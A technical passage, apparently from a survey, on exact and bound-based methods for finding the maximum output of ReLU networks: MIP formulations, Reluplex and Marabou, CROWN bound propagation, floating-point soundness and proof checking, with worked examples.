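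They then used the bounds in output optimization queries, with ten images per architecture and another one-hour limit. A third set of "naive" bounds, cruder than interval arithmetic, served as a baseline. On shallow networks, the naive bounds worked about as well as the others. MIP-based bounds led to the most queries solved to optimality and did best on the deepest networks. LP-based bounds did better overall at getting the gap below 1%, and beat MIP-based bounds on a network with two layers of 800 neurons.

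Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the comparison used only ten images per architecture. It also excluded the time spent computing the bounds, which favors the MIP-based bounds. This matters little when many queries share one input region, because they can all reuse the same bounds. For a single query, LP-based bounds seem the sensible default, and Badilla and colleagues suggest the same rule of thumb.

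### Why the coefficients grow with depth

With interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the widths of its incoming intervals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If these absolute weights add up to 4 for every neuron, each layer makes the intervals four times as wide before the ReLUs. If the ReLUs then cut off the negative half, the intervals are still twice as wide as those entering the layer. After ten layers, they are about a thousand times as wide as at the start, even if the network's true output hardly varies.

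Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, measured how several remedies affect this growth. They trained 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers to imitate three bumpy functions of two inputs (Peaks, Ackley and Himmelblau), then minimized each network's output using Gurobi with a 300-second limit. They also trained additional Peaks networks to test dropout.

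| Change | Queries solved, without → with | Interval width | Stable neurons (percentage points) | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 regularization, λ = 10⁻⁶ | 151 → 326 of 360 | × 0.13 | +15 | × 0.21 |
| L1 regularization, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 151 → 352 of 360 | × 0.05 | +12 | × 0.11 |
| L1 regularization, λ = 10⁻³ | 151 → 349 of 360 | × 0.009 | +38 | × 0.03 |
| Clipping at 2 | 608 → 609 of 720 | × 0.42 | +3 | × 0.93 |
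| 10% dropout | 217 → 146 of 240 | × 12.8 | −20 | × 5.8 |
| LP-based tightening | 911 → 912 of 1,080 | × 0.54 | +5.5 | × 0.57 |
| Rescaling | 303 → 307 of 360 | × 0.39 | 0 | × 0.94 |
| Rescaling, then LP-based tightening | 303 → 299 of 360 | × 0.16 | +7 | × 0.47 |

The time ratios cover only queries that Gurobi solved both with and without the change, so they exclude networks that Gurobi could solve only with the change.

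L1 regularization adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the error that training minimizes. It had by far the largest effect, making the networks easier to solve, but the highest values of λ also made them less accurate, especially on Ackley's function. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the networks much harder to solve. The number of linear regions does not fully explain these differences. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the networks had about 9% more regions than unregularized ones, but Gurobi solved them in about a fifth of the time. Tighter bounds and more stable neurons seem the more likely cause.

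Clipping caps the ReLU's output at a fixed value, here 2, so the intervals stay about the same width from layer to layer. But each neuron then needs a second binary variable to record whether it has reached the cap, which cancels most of the benefit.

Rescaling leaves a trained network's output unchanged, so it can help someone who has to analyse an existing network, unlike regularization, clipping and dropout, which all produce a different one. Because ReLU(c·s) = c·ReLU(s) for any positive c, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Plate and colleagues chose these factors to minimize the sum of the absolute weights and biases.

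Rescaling cut the average interval width by 61% but the solve time by only 6%. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's s, y, l and u by the same factor c, so the triangle changes size but not shape, and the relaxation gives the same upper bound. Any speedup must therefore come from rounding or from the solver happening to take a different path. Rescaling followed by LP-based tightening did better, but most of that gain probably comes from the tightening. The ratios of 0.47 and 0.57 also come from different sets of networks, and Plate and colleagues suspect that a few outliers account for much of the combined speedup.

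### Stronger formulations

Even with the best possible l and u, the triangle can be looser than necessary when a neuron has several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a neuron with s = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs range from 0 to 1, so l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, s is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.25. The triangle depends only on s, so it allows the same outputs at this corner as at inputs with the same sum in the middle of the square, where a relaxation has to allow larger outputs. A relaxation that treats x₁ and x₂ separately can rule out the 0.25 at the corner. The excess at such corners can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

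A formulation is ideal if its binary variables equal 0 or 1 at every corner of its relaxation. An ideal formulation gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron. The big-M encoding is ideal for a neuron with one input but generally not for a neuron with several.

The standard way to get an ideal formulation is to give each neuron its own copy of its inputs, but this extended formulation grows quickly. For a network with 784 inputs and 20 layers of 40 neurons, it needs about 63,000 continuous variables, while big-M needs about 1,600.

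Anderson and colleagues found an ideal formulation with no extra variables and one inequality for each subset of the neuron's inputs. In the example, the subset containing only x₂ gives y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a, which forces y = 0 when x₂ = 0. The empty subset and the full subset give the two big-M inequalities. A neuron with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets, far too many to list, so the solver starts with big-M and adds an inequality only when the current LP solution violates it. The most violated inequality is easy to find because each input contributes one of two terms, depending on whether it is in the subset, and the solver can pick the smaller term for each input separately.

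Inequalities added this way are called cuts. Anderson and colleagues tested their cuts on robustness queries for a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. They ran 100 queries on each of two versions of the network, with a 30-minute limit per query. The times and gaps below are (shifted) geometric means.

| Formulation | Time, standard training | Gap at the end | Time, L1 regularization | Gap at the end |
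|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 0.5% | 9 s | 0% |
| Extended | 890 s | 1.3% | 1,120 s | 3.0% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 6.0% | 435 s | 1.8% |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 126% | 1,646 s | 22% |

The solver failed to finish 79 of the 100 queries when it used the ordinary big-M formulation on the network with standard training. The new cuts made it about seven times faster on that network and nearly fifty times faster on the regularized one.

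Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, divide a neuron's inputs into N groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. The resulting formulation is equivalent to big-M with one group and ideal with one group per input. In between, it keeps only the inequalities for subsets made of whole groups, so two groups give 4 inequalities instead of 2⁷⁸⁴. In practice, the formulation adds one variable per group instead of listing the inequalities. Splitting a group always tightens the relaxation but makes each LP larger.

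They tested this on output optimization queries in which the changes to all pixels could total at most 5. On a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, big-M solved 38 of 100 queries within an hour, two groups solved 59, and four groups solved 48. On a CIFAR-10 network with layers of the same size, the figures were 62, 69 and 85. The best number of groups depends on the problem, and performance began to fall at about seven groups. Grouping inputs with similar weights worked well, but random groups could do worse than big-M.

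In tests by Tsay and colleagues, their partition-based formulation solved more queries than big-M with Anderson and colleagues' cuts added. This does not show which is better in general, because the gains from cuts depend on the network, the input region and the solver version. The partition-based formulation is easier to use because its constraints are fixed, so it does not require adding cuts during the search.

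Neither approach removes the error from combining neurons. Both unstable neurons in the small network have a single input, so big-M is already ideal for each, but the root bound is still 3.67 instead of 3. The relaxation of the whole network applies each neuron's triangle separately, even though all the neurons depend on the same x. Only branching, or a relaxation that covers several neurons at once, can close that part of the gap.

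### Smooth activation functions

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, which have no linear pieces for a big-M encoding to switch between, global solvers can use McCormick relaxations, which build bounds for a complicated function from bounds on its parts. On any interval, tanh lies between a convex curve and a concave one. Rules for sums and compositions carry these curves through the network and produce a concave function of x that the output never exceeds. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so the solver can easily maximize this function to get an upper bound on the output. To tighten the bound, the solver splits the input box and repeats the calculation on each part, where the curves fit more closely. It can therefore branch on inputs instead of neurons, which is practical with few inputs but not with hundreds, since halving every side of a box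 produces 8 boxes for 3 inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel digit image. Plate and colleagues note that Schweidtmann and Mitsos's 2019 paper on global optimization with embedded networks used the two-input Peaks function as a benchmark.

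## SMT solvers, and how a verifier becomes an optimizer

A MIP solver treats a network like any other list of constraints, with no special handling for ReLUs. Researchers who check software and hardware for errors instead applied SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers to networks. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula that contains arithmetic has a solution. For example, it can check whether any x between 0 and 3 makes the small network output at least 2.5. The solver returns SAT (satisfiable) along with such an x if one exists, or UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none exists.

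This makes it a verifier, so a single answer does not give the maximum.

### How Reluplex works

A ReLU with input s and output y can be written as a logical statement: either s ≥ 0 and y = s, or s ≤ 0 and y = 0. For N neurons, an ordinary SMT solver then has to work through up to 2ᴺ combinations of these cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of this work by building the ReLU into the arithmetic part of the solver. It extends simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs, so that a neuron's s and y can temporarily violate these conditions.

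Reluplex starts from a relaxation in which s and y are separate variables and y only has to be at least 0. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find values that satisfy all the linear equations and keep every variable within its bounds. If there are none, the current case is UNSAT.
2. Check whether y = max(0, s) for every neuron. If so, return SAT.
3. If not, pick a neuron that fails the check and repair it, by changing either y or s to match the other. This may push other variables out of bounds, so return to step 1.
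4. If the same neuron has already needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive.

Simplex sets some variables directly and computes the rest from them using the equations. To change a computed variable, it first swaps the roles of that variable and one it sets directly. This swap is called a pivot.

Here is one possible run on the small network when f must be at least 2.5. The outputs of the two unstable neurons are y₂ and y₃, and the numbers in brackets are what each ReLU should output for the current x.

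| Step | x | y₂ | y₃ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 |
| Raise f to 2.5 by moving x | 1.25 | 0 (0.25) | 0 (0) | 2.5 |
| Repair y₂ | 1.75 | 0.25 (0.75) | 0 (0) | 2.5 |
| Repair y₂ | 2.75 | 0.75 (1.75) | 0 (0.75) | 2.5 |
| Repair y₂ | 4.75 | 1.75 (3.75) | 0 (2.75) | 2.5 |
| Bring x back to 3 by moving y₃ | 3 | 1.75 (2) | 0.7 (1) | 2.5 |
| Repair y₂ | 3 | 2 (2) | 0.9 (1) | 2.5 |
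| Repair y₃ by moving f | 3 | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 3 |

The equation f = 2x − 4y₂ + 5y₃ holds in every row. Only the starting row and the last row satisfy both ReLUs, and the starting row's output is too small. The run ends with SAT at x = 3 without splitting.

Repairs alone cannot prove that a query such as f ≥ 3.5 is UNSAT. The relaxation has solutions, for example x = 1, y₂ = 0 and y₃ = 0.3, but no network input satisfies the query, so the repairs could go on forever. Splitting on both neurons gives four cases. One is impossible, and the output is at most 2, 2 and 3 in the other three, so all four are UNSAT and so is the query.

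Two other techniques reduce the number of splits. In the first, Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the bounds on variables, which can show that a neuron is stable. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. The second, conflict analysis, comes from ordinary SMT solvers. If the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo splits eight, seven and six at once instead of exploring their other halves.

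### What Reluplex could solve

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLUs, to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. The first test used two of these networks and eight queries about whether one output could reach a given value. All eight were satisfiable, and each solver had four hours.

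Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Of four general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones that required splitting.

Proving that no input can produce a given value took much longer. One safety property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, which makes it a yes-or-no version of an output optimization query. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs averaged about 2.7 hours and took 1.5 million splits in total.

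Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the first version as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. Marabou's algorithm has since changed. Its entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) used a specialized convex optimization procedure and divided queries among several processors.

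### Finding the maximum by bisection

The simplest way to find a maximum with a verifier is to test a series of thresholds. Given a lower and an upper limit on the maximum, the user checks whether the output can reach their midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new lower limit if the result is SAT and the new upper limit if it is UNSAT, so each call halves the interval.

For the small network, the MIP relaxation gave an incumbent of 2 and an upper bound of 11/3. Bisection starts at the midpoint, 2.83, where the verifier returns SAT. It returns UNSAT at the next two midpoints, 3.25 and 3.04. Reducing the bracket's width from 5/3 to below 10⁻⁴ takes 15 calls, because 14 leave it at 1.02 × 10⁻⁴.

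A good guess at the maximum could avoid most of this effort. If we already know that x = 3 gives an output of 3, we can ask the verifier whether the output can reach 3.0001. A single UNSAT answer then proves that 3 is within 10⁻⁴ of the maximum. The verifier's SAT answers can also provide good guesses, since the input it returns may give an output above the threshold. In the run above, the threshold was 2.5, but the returned input gives 3.

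Bisection works with any complete verifier without changes to its code. It also suits the minimum perturbation query, where the user bisects on the size of the input region. Carlini and colleagues found their smallest adversarial perturbations this way. However, every call starts a new search that repeats much of the work of earlier ones. For example, a call that rules out outputs above 3.04 repeats much of the search from an earlier call that ruled out outputs above 3.25.

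### MarabouOpt: one search instead of many

Strong and colleagues modified Marabou to find the maximum in a single search. Their optimizer, MarabouOpt, keeps Marabou's splits but gives each linear program an objective to maximize, so the search becomes branch and bound, as in a MIP solver. When MarabouOpt finds an input whose output exceeds the incumbent, it raises the incumbent and keeps searching, whereas Marabou would stop at the first input above its threshold.

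For an unstable neuron, MarabouOpt's relaxation requires y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y ≤ u, where u is the neuron's upper bound. The last constraint replaces the sloping upper side of the triangle relaxation with a horizontal one. In the small network, y₃ can then be 1 for any x, so the LP maximizes 2x − 4·max(0, x − 1) + 5. The maximum is 7, at x = 1, compared with 3.67 for the triangle relaxation.

The solution at x = 1 has y₃ = 1 where the ReLU outputs 0, so the solver has to split. If it splits on the last neuron, the inactive case has a maximum of 2 and the active case a maximum of 3, and both solutions satisfy all the ReLUs. The solver therefore proves that the maximum is 3 by solving three LPs, the same number the MIP solver needed with its tighter relaxation.

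The choice of which neuron to split on affects how many LPs the solver needs. Strong and colleagues mention two possible rules, splitting on the earliest undecided ReLU or on the one that the LP solution violates most. At x = 1 the violation is 0 for y₂ and 1 for y₃, so the second rule picks y₃. The first rule picks y₂, which leaves both cases at 7 and makes the solver split each of them on y₃, for seven LPs in total. Tightening the bounds after the first split would make two of these unnecessary, because x ≤ 1 implies that y₃ is inactive.

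### How the exact solvers compare

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with MarabouBin, which bisects using the ordinary Marabou verifier until the bracket is below 10⁻⁴. Each query had one processor, 8 GB of memory and two hours. The 785 queries came in four sets:

- **ACAS Xu, output:** the largest amount by which the expected output can exceed another one, over four input regions for each of the 45 networks.
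- **ACAS Xu, perturbation:** the smallest change to one input that produces a bad output.
- **TinyTaxiNet, output:** the largest distance from the runway centre line that a network can predict from a 16 × 8 pixel image, for networks with 32 to 128 ReLUs.
- **MNIST, perturbation:** the smallest change of up to 0.05 per pixel that makes a digit classifier give a chosen wrong answer, for networks with 100 to 800 ReLUs.

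The table gives the number of queries each solver finished, with the total time it spent on those queries in brackets.

| Query set | Queries | MIPVerify | MarabouBin | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, output | 180 | 90 (1,169 s) | 82 (107,422 s) | 97 (61,864 s) |
| ACAS Xu, perturbation | 225 | 138 (300,558 s) | 123 (504,615 s) | 174 (226,431 s) |
| TinyTaxiNet, output | 180 | 180 (3,150 s) | 120 (20,237 s) | 126 (6,144 s) |
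| MNIST, perturbation | 200 | 61 (99,127 s) | 29 (53,301 s) | 14 (13,209 s) |
| All | 785 | 469 | 354 | 411 |

Each solver's total time covers only the queries it solved, so the totals are not directly comparable. On the ACAS Xu output queries, MIPVerify appears about fifty times faster than MarabouOpt, but MarabouOpt's total includes hard queries on which MIPVerify ran out of time. If every unsolved query is counted at its full two hours, the totals are nearly equal, at about 649,000 seconds for MIPVerify and 659,000 for MarabouOpt. On MNIST, the bias favors MarabouOpt, which has by far the lowest total only because it solved so few queries.

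A fairer reading is that MIPVerify was much faster on the easy ACAS Xu queries, while MarabouOpt could finish some of the harder ones. This fits what Katz and colleagues saw with Gurobi, which also solved ACAS Xu queries either in about a second or not at all.

Together, the solvers finished 522 of the 785 queries. Of these, 86 were solved only by MIPVerify, 36 only by MarabouOpt and 3 only by MarabouBin, so running MIPVerify and MarabouOpt in parallel would have solved all but 3. When a query is important and a spare processor is available, running both seems better than trying to predict which one will succeed.

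The integrated search beat bisection on three of the four sets, but on MNIST bisection solved twice as many queries. Strong and colleagues found this surprising and left it for further study. It may be because MarabouBin starts with half the maximum perturbation. If it finds an adversarial input there, it never has to search the full region, where more neurons are unstable.

These results are several years old, and verifiers have improved a great deal since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, and Marabou is not among them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still follows the design of an SMT solver. The competition's queries are all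 yes-or-no questions, so the results do not measure how well these tools would find a maximum, but any complete tool could find one by bisection.

### Reachability, and splitting the inputs

Reachability methods compute the set of outputs that a network can produce. Exact methods, such as ExactReach and NNV, propagate the input region through the network layer by layer and split it wherever a ReLU switches, so the output set is a union of convex sets. For the small network, these sets are the intervals [0, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 3], one for each linear region, and the maximum is the largest endpoint, 3.

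In general, finding the maximum takes one LP per piece. Strong and colleagues note that this can be less work than verification, which takes one LP per piece for every inequality in the property. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially. A method must also record which inputs led to each piece, or it will find the maximum without an input that attains it.

For ReLU networks with few inputs, an optimizer can also split the input region instead of the neurons. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) does this and encloses the possible outputs of each part of the region in a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The maximum of a linear function over a zonotope is its value at the centre plus the absolute values of the vectors' contributions. ZoPE therefore needs no LP for an output optimization query, so it can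 split very often.

For an unstable neuron, the zonotope replaces the triangle with a parallelogram. The upper side stays the same, and the lower side becomes a parallel line through the origin. On the whole interval from 0 to 3, this gives the small network an upper bound of 5.67. After one split at 1.5, the bound is 2.33 on the left half and 3 on the right half, so the overall bound is 3, the true maximum.

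The incumbent improves more slowly. ZoPE evaluates the network only at the centre of each part, and after the first split its best value is 1.5, at x = 0.75. Each later split halves the centre's remaining distance to x = 3, and the certified gap falls below 10⁻⁴ after 16 splits in all. Evaluating the endpoint x = 3 would have closed the gap at once. This may matter less on real networks. ZoPE's developers tried using gradients to pick a better point and found little benefit, because the loose upper bound usually accounted for most of the gap.

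The ZoPE paper reports that ZoPE was more than 25 times faster than the next best of three verifiers, including Marabou, on the same "clear of conflict" property that took Reluplex hours per network. On a set of linear output queries, it was 85 times faster than a MIP-based baseline that its authors implemented themselves. Both speedups are for networks with few inputs.

### What "exact" means on a computer

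An exact solver's guarantee depends on exact arithmetic. General SMT solvers compute with fractions to avoid rounding. Katz and colleagues estimate that this is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a fixed number of digits. Reluplex can need millions of pivots on a large network, and with fractions, the numerators and denominators can become very long. Optimization modulo theories solvers, which extend SMT solvers to find maxima, also avoid rounding and have the same problem.

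Reluplex therefore uses floating-point numbers and monitors the error. Every 5,000 pivots, it recomputes the variables from the original equations and adds up the differences. If the total is above 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds its current equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

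The network itself is a second source of error because it also runs in floating-point arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting 16,777,216 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same terms in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network and input, and a correct proof about the network in real arithmetic may not hold for one of them.

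Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these floating-point errors can produce false guarantees. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Their attack exploits rounding in the verifier's MIP solver.

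For most output optimization queries on ordinary networks, rounding probably does little harm. A yes-or-no answer is more fragile, because a tiny error can flip it when the maximum is very close to the threshold. Someone who knows the maximum can see how close it is to the threshold and leave a margin. But a margin of 10⁻⁴ does not protect against a network built to exploit rounding, so the source of the network matters too.

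The same problem arose in VNN-COMP. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required each counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly and ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that missed an output constraint by at most 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but it could not overturn another tool's UNSAT result.

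Even so, the organizers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for the verifier nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN. These counts include SAT answers that came without a counterexample, so we can't tell from them how many results were false proofs. They could also miss some false proofs, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer and can reject an UNSAT only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

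### Proofs that another program can check

A SAT answer, or the incumbent in an output optimization query, is easy to check by running the network on the input. Checking an UNSAT answer or an upper bound is harder and requires a record of how the solver derived it.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such a record to Marabou. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes the record as a tree that branches at each split on a ReLU. Each leaf holds multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. The tree also stores a short proof for every bound the solver tightened.

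The small network shows how little the checker has to do. To prove that no input gives an output of 3.5 or more, split on the last neuron:

- **Active:** here y₃ = x − 2, so f = 7x − 10 − 4y₂. Adding 4 times the constraint y₂ ≥ x − 1 gives f ≤ 3x − 6, and adding 3 times the constraint x ≤ 3 gives f ≤ 3.
- **Inactive:** here y₃ = 0, so f = 2x − 4y₂. Adding 2 times y₂ ≥ x − 1 and 2 times y₂ ≥ 0 gives f ≤ 2.

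Both results contradict f ≥ 3.5. The checker only multiplies and adds a few numbers, which it can do in exact fractions, so any rounding used to find the multipliers does not matter. Checkable proofs also make bisection more attractive than it looks from runtime alone. The last UNSAT answer establishes the final upper bound, so the user needs to check only that one proof and run the network on the best input.

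The 2022 proofs don't cover the simplification Marabou performs on each query before it starts recording. Some of the proofs also had incorrect leaves, probably because of numerical instability. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is prone to some of the same numerical errors it is supposed to catch. The Imandra checker is a separate program, written in a language that also lets its developers prove theorems about its code.

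The other difficulty is the size of the proof tree, which grows with the number of splits and can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Storing it can take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) traces which recorded steps the final contradictions depend on. Its main algorithm made Marabou's proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks, with overhead its developers consider reasonable. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for UNSAT answers, though Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal.

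## Fast upper bounds, and combining them with gradient search

MIP and SMT solvers get most of their upper bounds from linear programs, and a hard query can require thousands of them. Linear bound propagation instead computes an upper bound with a series of matrix multiplications. Its bounds are often looser, but they are so fast to compute that the strongest verifiers now base their search on them. Most of these verifiers use some version of CROWN, a method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

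### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

If the input s of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, the neuron's output is at most u(s − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle relaxation, and at least α·s for any α from 0 to 1. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no approximation.

CROWN starts at the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's values. It replaces each value that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each value that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the numbers that enter the layer's ReLUs, and those are linear functions of the layer before. Repeating this back to the input gives a vector a and a number b such that

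cᵀf(x) ≤ aᵀx + b for every x in the region.

On a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, the linear upper bound aᵀx + b is at most aᵀx₀ + b + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), so maximizing it doesn't require a solver.

In the small network, the middle neuron has coefficient −4 and gets the lower line α(x − 1). The last neuron has coefficient 5 and gets the upper line x/3. Therefore

f(x) ≤ 2x − 4α(x − 1) + 5x/3 = (11/3 − 4α)x + 4α.

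| α | Line above f | Upper bound on 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11x/3 | 11, at x = 3 |
| 2/3 | x + 8/3 | 5.67, at x = 3 |
| 11/12 | 11/3 | 3.67, everywhere |
| 1 | 4 − x/3 | 4, at x = 0 |

With α = 0, the bound leaves out the middle neuron and is no better than the crude bound of 11. With α = 2/3, the two lines are parallel, which gives the same bound as ZoPE's parallelogram. The best choice is α = 11/12, where the upper bound is a flat line. A smaller α raises that line at x = 3, and a larger α raises it at x = 0.

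This best bound, 11/3, is also the maximum of the linear program. The LP enforces both lower sides of the triangle, while propagation uses a single line that lies on or below them, so no choice of α can give a tighter bound than the LP for the same l and u.

CROWN chooses the lines separately for each neuron. A simple rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. For the middle neuron, l = −1 and u = 2, so the rule gives α = 1 and the bound is 4. The same approach works for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, with different lines.

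A later version, α-CROWN, finds α by gradient descent on the bound. In the small network, the bound changes by −8 per unit of α below 11/12 and by 4 per unit above it. Starting from α = 1, two steps of size 0.01 lead to α = 0.92 and a bound of 3.68. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid upper bound, so the descent can stop at any time, and a poor α only makes the bound looser. Gradient search on the input is much riskier, because ending at a poor input can leave the user believing that the maximum is lower than it is.

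CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it can get by running the same backward calculation from that neuron. The α,β-CROWN team reports tuning these earlier bounds together with the final one, in a description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tighter l and u make the triangles smaller, so the resulting bound can be tighter than one from an LP that uses the original l and u.

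### Why this runs well on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can do the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once. The simplex algorithm is poorly suited to a GPU because each pivot depends on the one before it, and two linear programs rarely need the same pivots. Propagation does the same matrix multiplications for every case in a branch-and-bound search, so a GPU can bound hundreds or thousands of cases together.

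One backward pass through the 800-ReLU network that Strong and colleagues tested takes about 62,000 multiplications. Bounding a thousand cases takes about 62 million if they share the same l and u, and tuning α multiplies this by the number of descent steps. By comparison, an LP for a single case has about 1,600 variables. Looser bounds require the search to examine more cases, but the extra computation is usually manageable.

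Linear programs and MIPs are still useful for small networks, where α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to a MIP solver along with the tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN.

### Split constraints and cutting planes

Splitting on a neuron replaces its two lines with an exact formula, y = s if it is active and y = 0 if it is inactive. The split also restricts the inputs to those with s ≥ 0 in the active case and s ≤ 0 in the inactive case. Plain propagation ignores this restriction, which can make its bounds much too loose.

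β-CROWN adds the restriction to the bound with a multiplier. If the middle neuron of the small network is inactive, x is at most 1. Plain propagation gives f(x) ≤ 11x/3, which is 11 at x = 3, although that input does not belong to this case. For any β ≥ 0, the term β(1 − x) is never negative when x ≤ 1, so

f(x) ≤ 11x/3 + β(1 − x)

is also valid for the case. With β = 11/3, the right side is 11/3 for every x. Gradient descent can find β together with α.

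A stronger option is to use the restriction to shrink the input region and then recompute l and u. If x is at most 1, the last neuron is inactive too and f(x) = 2x, so the bound is 2. The table compares the three approaches on both halves of the split, using the best α or β.

| Middle neuron | Plain propagation | With β | With a smaller region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive (x ≤ 1) | 11 | 3.67 | 2 |
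| Active (x ≥ 1) | 4 | 3.67 | 3 |

Only the last column proves that the maximum is 3. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, takes a similar approach. It removes parts of the region that cannot contain a solution and tightens the neuron bounds. The team reports that for one type of problem, verifying the stability of neural network controllers, it cut both problem size and runtime by more than half.

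Cutting planes can tighten the bound without a split. On the interval from 0 to 3, the outputs of the two unstable neurons always satisfy y₃ ≤ y₂/2, because y₂ has already reached 1 when y₃ starts to rise from 0. Using this inequality in f = 2x − 4y₂ + 5y₃ gives

f ≤ 2x − 1.5y₂ ≤ 2x − 1.5(x − 1) = 0.5x + 1.5,

which is at most 3. A single cut thus removes the whole error that the separate triangles left.

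GCP-CROWN adds general cuts of this kind to bound propagation, with a separate multiplier for each cut. BICCOS derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search. For example, if the search has shown that no input with neuron i active and neuron j inactive can beat the incumbent, then any better solution must satisfy aᵢ ≤ aⱼ, where aᵢ and aⱼ are the neurons' binary variables. That inequality can tighten the bounds in all the remaining cases.

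### One search with two kinds of bound

Gradient search can supply the incumbent while propagation supplies the upper bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes the general branch-and-bound procedure and shows that Reluplex is a special case of it. To find a maximum, the combined search uses the same branch and bound as a MIP solver, but bounds each case with propagation instead of linear programs. It also runs gradient search once on the whole region and then briefly inside each new case, raising the incumbent whenever it finds a better output. The search ends when the certified gap is within tolerance or time runs out.

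On the small network, PGD from x = 1.5 gives a lower bound of 2 and α-CROWN gives an upper bound of 3.67, the same bounds the MIP solver had at its root. As in the MIP search, splitting on the last neuron leaves only the active case, where x is at least 2 and the upper bound is 3. PGD started from any point above 2 then reaches an output of 3, which closes the gap.

The split therefore also keeps the gradient search from starting in the wrong basin. This can matter far more with many inputs. On the network that adds up 20 copies of the small one, gradient search from a random start almost never reaches the maximum of 60. Branch and bound reaches the right basin after 20 splits if it splits on the last neuron of each copy in turn and always continues with the case that has the higher bound.

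Proving that 60 is the maximum takes much longer. Each copy that the search has not yet split contributes 3.67 to the upper bound instead of 3, so many cases with some neurons inactive still have bounds above 60. Even starting with an incumbent of 60, the search needs 6,784 splits in this order. A better incumbent would not help, because it only lets the search discard cases whose bounds are below the true maximum. Tighter bounds can reduce the number of splits. For example, adding the cut y₃ ≤ y₂/2 for each copy lowers the first upper bound to 60, so the search needs none.

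### Using an attack to shrink an exact search

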